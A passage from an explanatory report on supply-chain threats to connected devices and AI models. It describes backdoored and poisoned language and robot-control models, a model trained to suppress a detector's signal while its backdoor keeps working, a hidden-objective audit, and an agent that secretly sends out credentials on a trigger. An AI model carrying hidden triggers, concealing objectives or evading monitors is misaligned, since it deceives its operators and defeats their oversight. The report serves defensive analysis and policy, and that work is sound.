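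The method correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar then acted as an attacker and trained a model to suppress the measurement that the method relies on. The method failed every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

Haselhorst and colleagues, by contrast, report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble a clean one could not hide the signal from their detector without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tried one natural form of attack, and a better one may exist. The backdoors in these experiments also came from ordinary training on poisoned data, so the results do not apply to the undetectable kind that a dishonest supplier could build.

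Triggers based on meaning are still difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028", and gave their tools the hidden behaviour in advance. The tools recovered the condition in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A model can also have an unwanted aim that affects its behaviour without any trigger. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to do whatever the model had learned would get high scores, even mistaken ones, from reward models, which are programs that grade a language model's answers during training.

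The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, provoking odd behaviour and examining the model's internal activity.

The result is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective if they have enough access, but one failure is not much evidence that the task is impossible without it. The result also does not show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the same teams had both. This matters to buyers because developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but not the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of audit as feasible but labour-intensive, so a robot maker could hardly repeat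 it for every new version of a model.

### Catching a backdoor as it acts

An operator who cannot find a trigger in advance may still detect when it takes effect by using a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In TrojAI's tests on 40 language models, probes scored 0.998 at detecting active backdoors when the hidden response came straight after the trigger, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score fell to 0.865 when the response could come later in the text.

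These probes had been trained on examples that contained the trigger, which a real operator would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which probes trained on general examples unrelated to the trigger still scored above 0.99 on models like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. Nobody knows whether they would do as well on a backdoor whose designer expected a probe.

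Recognising a backdoor does not necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features prevented the change.

Monitoring only an agent's text output can miss an attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but secretly sends out login credentials when the trigger is present. A separate program that checks each action before it happens could block this without access to the model's weights. However, such defences are hard to compare. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026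 and found no benchmark for agents that covered attacks waiting for a trigger.

### Models that control robots

Research on robots has so far focused more on planting backdoors than on finding them. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It learns largely from demonstrations, which an attacker could poison. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for four such models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, and tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms.

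Earlier attacks often just made the robot fail. This attack aimed to make it complete a different multi-step task chosen by the attacker, and it outperformed every other attack in the comparison. A robot that competently does the wrong task may be harder to diagnose than one that drops things, because staff could easily assume it misunderstood the instruction.

Robot makers often fine-tune a general model for their own machines. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) concerns backdoors designed to survive this fine-tuning, which might be expected to weaken them.

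No one appears to have published a detection rate for large models that drive physical robots or vehicles. TrojAI's 1,912 simulated agents come closest, but their tasks were much simpler, and some of the models had only a few small layers. Microsoft has not tried its scanner on models that take images as well as text. TrojAI's detectors transferred badly between types of model, so a robot maker cannot assume that the 88% detection rate for language models would apply to its own models.

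### Backdoors outside the laboratory

All the backdoors described so far in this section were made for experiments. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in real use. Tests of TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same detectors often failed on unfamiliar models. People have, however, found ordinary malware hidden in model files in repositories.

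Some developers plant triggers for harmless reasons. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model trained from the start to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Other developers add triggers as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models. Microsoft says its scanner may miss these fingerprints.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a more ambiguous case. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that 19% of the model's code had serious security flaws when the request was neutral. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location made no difference to the programming task.

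CrowdStrike suggested that the less secure code might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. It did not conclude that anyone had planted a trigger, although an irrelevant word that makes code less secure looks like one and resembles the trigger for the insecure-code model in *Sleeper Agents*. The size of the change fits CrowdStrike's explanation better than sabotage, since an attacker would probably want a more reliable trigger. This isn't proof, because an attacker might also prefer an effect small enough to pass for an accident.

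Microsoft's scanner flags a phrase for causing insecure code only if the phrase at least doubles the rate of flaws, so it would have missed this effect, a 43% increase. Further tests of the model could establish how large the effect is and which words cause it, but they would be unlikely to reveal why it exists. The training data might reveal why if it contained examples that paired these words with insecure code, but DeepSeek has published the model's weights and not its training data.

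## Measures that limit a supplier's power over a fleet

An inspector who finds nothing in a component can seldom rule out a hidden function, and the next update may change the component anyway. Operators can also limit how many devices a compromised supplier can reach, or how quickly it can reach them. Governments can exclude a supplier or impose legal duties on all suppliers. Hardly anyone has run controlled tests of these measures, so the most useful check is to ask what each would have done in a known case.

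### Slowing down releases

In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small share of devices, watches them for trouble, and only then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped at the first crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company began staging releases of these files after the outage. Staged releases do much less against a delayed backdoor like the one at SolarWinds. An intruder who controls the release system can skip the stages unless the customer's devices enforce them.

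A waiting period keeps every device on the old version for a fixed time. Microsoft introduced one in June 2026 for extensions to Visual Studio Code (VS Code), its widely used code editor. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) explains that automatic updates now wait two hours after publication, to allow time to catch and withdraw a malicious version. Users can still update manually without waiting. Since version 1.125, released two weeks later, they can also set the length of the delay, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.125* (2026).

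None of the attacks below involved VS Code, but their timing shows what such a delay can do.

| Attack | Time until withdrawal or discovery | Effect of a two-hour wait | Effect of a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOMEI, each tampering | 5–10 minutes | avoids it | avoids it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | avoids it | avoids it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | cuts exposure to about half an hour | avoids it |
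| Telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | cuts exposure to 1 hour 42 minutes | avoids it |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | none | none |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | nearly nine months | none | none |

The AOMEI row assumes that the program fetches its instructions again after the wait, by which time the attackers had restored the original files.

Delaying updates works partly because other users install them sooner and expose the bad ones. If everyone had waited three days, the March attack on LiteLLM would not have crashed the computer that led to its discovery. Automated scanners can examine a new version without installing it on a customer's machine, but they don't catch everything. SC Media's *VS Code adds 2-hour delay for extension updates* reports that the delay does not apply to trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. This exemption is convenient, but customers also trusted SolarWinds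 and ASUS, whose updates attackers compromised.

#### Delayed repairs

Delaying updates also delays repairs, and publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. Suppose an operator receives four urgent repairs a year, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of using a known flaw to break into the fleet on each day it stays open. A three-day wait adds 12 days of exposure a year and about 1.2% to the yearly risk. The wait is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a malicious update that someone would expose within three days is 3%, but it leaves the operator worse off if that chance is only 0.5%. A two-hour wait adds only about 0.03%, so it is easy to justify even though it stops fewer attacks.

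These rates are invented, and few operators could estimate their own. Operators usually balance speed against caution by adding a fast route for urgent repairs, but an attacker who controls the release system would mark the malicious version as urgent. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to release bug fixes faster in the same week that an intruder used its release process. A fast route therefore needs stricter approval than the ordinary one, which is awkward because people use it when they are in a hurry.

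### Approvals, public logs and bills of materials

A supplier can require several people to sign each release. Suppose a release needs three of five signing keys, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given key. If the thefts are independent, the attacker has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing at least three keys, compared with 1 in 100 if the supplier used a single key.

Thefts of signing keys may not be independent, since the LiteLLM intruder used one forgotten key to reach the tokens of two engineers. Keys kept on separate physical devices would be harder to steal together. The customer's device should also check for all the signatures itself, because an intruder can switch off a rule enforced only on the supplier's server.

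Requiring extra signatures would have stopped the SolarWinds attack only if each signer had compiled the software separately and compared the results, which is easiest when the build is reproducible. These checks take staff time, and many open-source projects have only one maintainer.

A public log is a list of releases that a supplier can add to but cannot edit without detection. Google keeps one for its Pixel phone firmware. In the strictest version, a device refuses any update whose digest is missing from the log. Under that rule, the AOMEI attackers would have had to enter their malicious package in the log, leaving a permanent record of an attack that otherwise vanished within minutes. A log also makes it hard to secretly send one customer a special version.

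Someone has to read the log, however, and LiteLLM's malicious October release would probably have looked like an ordinary one there. The log would also omit commands like those that wiped Viasat's modems, because they are not releases. A record of old versions still helps investigators. Kaspersky could trace Keenadu back to August 2023 because Alldocube had kept its old firmware online.

A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would have helped most with the Treck library, whose users often did not know they had it. The list would have needed a consistent name for the library, which was sold under at least eight names. It would not have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the supplier did not know about the added code and so would not have listed it. A bill of materials mainly saves time after someone discovers a problem, and the supplier has to update it for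 every release to keep it useful.

### Local control and second suppliers

Enercon's wind turbines kept generating electricity after the Viasat attack because they could run without their satellite link. A delivery robot built on the same principle would brake, avoid people and pull over safely without a cloud connection. A small separate controller could also block dangerous commands, such as one to drive faster than walking pace, as long as the supplier cannot replace the controller's software remotely.

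Cutting a supplier's remote connection altogether makes updates more laborious. DJI used its connection to repair thousands of vacuums within days. If a technician instead had to spend half an hour updating each robot in a fleet of 2,050, one update would take more than 1,000 hours of work. As a compromise, Ruter plans to keep the connection to its Yutong buses but hold updates until it has inspected them, so that it decides what reaches the buses.

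A second supplier makes losing a whole fleet much less likely, though it raises the chance of losing half. The benefit shrinks if both suppliers use the same component, as Volkswagen and Fiat did with Bosch's engine computer. The operator also has to maintain two sets of software and spare parts. Dividing one supplier's network can give some of the same protection more cheaply, as it did for Viasat.

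### Excluding foreign equipment

The US bans new models of foreign-made inverters and advanced robots through radio licensing. On 28 July 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, added both to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. A device that emits radio signals generally needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell it, and the FCC no longer authorises listed devices, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The ban depends on where a device is made, so it applies to a German company's German-made inverter as well as a Chinese one.

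Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* that American factories cannot supply the whole domestic inverter market, a serious problem for solar projects still in development. Shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier.

Three weeks later the FCC (2026) changed the definition, following new findings from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War:

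- Inverters that cannot connect to the public grid came off the list, because a failure would have only local effects.
- Inverters with wired remote connections came under the ban, along with those designed to accept a communication module later.
- Inverters eligible for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign. Nor do those made in the United States if domestic parts make up more than 65% of component costs, or 75% from 2029.

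The first two changes make the ban fit the danger better, since an attacker who wants to disrupt the grid needs inverters that are connected to it and reachable from outside. The cost test has little to do with security. A communication module is such a small part of an inverter's cost that an inverter could pass the test with a foreign module inside.

On 26 August, President Trump signed a broader order on equipment for the high-voltage grid, including transformers, large batteries and utility-scale inverters. Under the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), a purchase becomes illegal only after the Energy Secretary finds that a "Covered Foreign Entity" supplied the equipment, or its firmware, maintenance or remote access, and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Some headlines nonetheless called the order a ban.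 Norman (2026), in *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*, counts 24 countries on the underlying embargo and sanctions lists, most importantly China. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish rules.

The order also lets the Energy Secretary make owners isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already installed, after considering the effect on reliability and whether secure replacements exist. Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* says this could mean new costs for utilities. The FCC's ban is cheaper because it doesn't affect installed inverters, but it also leaves their suppliers' access in place.

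The European Union has taken a milder approach. *The real cybersecurity debate around chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) reports that the European Commission decided to restrict EU funding for projects that use inverters and other energy technology from "high-risk" vendors. Developers who don't need EU money can presumably still buy this equipment.

A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 restricts Chinese and Russian technology in the systems that connect a car to the outside world and in the software that drives it automatically. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the connection hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Carmakers can keep using Chinese or Russian code completed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under those countries' control maintains or changes it afterwards. This condition ends the supplier's access through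 updates, but a backdoor already in the code would remain. The rule applies to passenger vehicles below about 4.5 tonnes, so it does not cover city buses like Ruter's.

#### Whether the country matters

The case for excluding a supplier is that most of the technical measures are designed for attacks by outsiders on an honest supplier. A dishonest supplier can approve its own malicious release, log it and describe it correctly in a bill of materials. A government may also be able to order a supplier to misuse its access, and a contract with the customer would offer little protection.

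One objection to excluding suppliers based on where they are located is that remote access creates the risk wherever the supplier is based. SolarWinds, Viasat and CrowdStrike are American companies, and M.E.Doc was a Ukrainian product that attackers used against Ukraine. An outsider could still switch off an inverter made in Ohio if its control service were badly protected. Exclusion can also increase the remaining suppliers' market shares.

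Suppose four suppliers each serve a quarter of a fleet. The operator trusts two of them, which each have a 1% chance of compromise, and distrusts the other two, which each have a 10% chance. The table shows what happens if the operator drops the distrusted pair and divides the fleet between the trusted pair.

| Arrangement | Average share of fleet lost | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|
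| Keep all four, compromises independent | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Keep all four, distrusted pair always compromised together | 5.5% | 10% |
| Exclude the distrusted pair | 1% | 2% |

Excluding the distrusted suppliers greatly reduces the average loss, whether compromises are independent or ordered by one government. But if compromises are independent, exclusion slightly raises the chance of losing half the fleet, even though the excluded suppliers were ten times as risky as the others. If one government could order both distrusted suppliers to act on the same day, exclusion cuts that chance by four-fifths. The case for excluding suppliers by country is therefore much stronger when the threat is a hostile government than when it is criminals or accidental flaws.

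The two approaches work best together. A country that replaces Chinese inverters with domestic ones but leaves remote access unchanged removes only one possible attacker. Restricting what any supplier can do remotely would also protect against other attackers, though owners would lose some convenience and some repairs would take longer.

### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees argued that American companies were repeating with AI the mistake they had made with Huawei. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the chairmen noted that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks. They think AI models will be harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build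 them into other products.

The investigators' best example of this is Composer 2, the main model in the Cursor programming tool. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the original model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a search of their payments would have missed this.

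*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report that recommends an AI bill of materials, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an American programme to develop open-weight models. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These recommendations are not law.

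The comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairmen suggest. A network supplier can send new software to equipment it has sold, but a developer cannot change weights that a customer has downloaded and runs on its own servers. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Models are also far easier to replace than radios on thousands of masts. DoorDash said that one embedded model could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most others almost immediately.

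A backdoor already in the weights would still work on an American server. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relates that the report also cites findings like CrowdStrike's about politically sensitive prompts and insecure code. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences, which fits the mixed results of backdoor detectors. A good result from the evaluations they recommend would therefore offer only limited reassurance.

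Excluding the Chinese models would cost money. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but the chairmen also acknowledge that no American alternative matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

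The bill of materials is probably the most useful of the proposals. It would let a buyer find every product derived from a model if someone later discovered a backdoor in it, whatever country the model came from. It depends on developers declaring which models they built on, which Anysphere had not done publicly until an outsider noticed.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon has also used a supply-chain law against an American AI developer, without alleging that anyone had tampered with a product. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within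 180 days.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department had reasons besides the refusal. An official cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The official also doubted whether the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

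A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 procurement law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In response to the point about the kill switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department could not use old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law covers deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions on how customers use its product.

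Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. This is a legitimate concern for a customer, because software that stops working during an operation does the same harm whatever the supplier's motives.

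But the majority's reading could apply to almost any company that supplies new versions of its software, so such a designation is weak evidence that one supplier is more dangerous than another. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

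In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and called the government's supporting record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The appeals judges said they did not dispute that court's conclusions under the narrower law.

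The designation under the 2018 law still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The main worry about Chinese open-weight models is what the file may already contain, whereas the Pentagon worries about what Anthropic may later change or refuse. A customer could reduce the second risk by keeping a fixed copy of a model that the supplier cannot alter or switch off, but would then miss improvements and repairs. Operators who delay updates to their robots face the same choice.

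### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on makers of nearly all connected hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It also covers cloud services that a product needs to perform its functions. Cars and medical devices are among the exceptions, because they have their own rules.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product, or of a severe security incident affecting it, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. A hijacked update channel counts as a severe incident. If AOMEI's attackers had struck after that date, the company would have had to report any tampering it knew of and tell its EU customers what to do. But the duty starts only when the maker becomes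 aware of the problem, and AOMEI at first saw nothing wrong on its server.

Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027:

- A maker must not sell a product with known exploitable flaws, and must check the components it gets from others.
- It must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies, though it need not publish it.
- It must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.
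- Where technically feasible, it must provide security updates separately from new features.

The last duty should ease the conflict between caution and repair, because an operator could install a small security fix quickly and hold back the rest for inspection. The bill of materials is less ambitious, since a list of direct dependencies would have left out more than half of the packages in the AI system that Cesarano and Monperrus examined. Makers will have to pay for all this work, which will be hardest for small ones. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

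Under the act, products should also generally install security updates automatically unless the user opts out or postpones them. That is sensible for households, which rarely install updates themselves, but it keeps open the channel that the SolarWinds and ASUS attackers used. For most products the maker assesses its own compliance, so the act will do more to reduce carelessness than to stop a supplier from hiding a function on purpose, as Volkswagen did in cars whose compliance it had vouched for.
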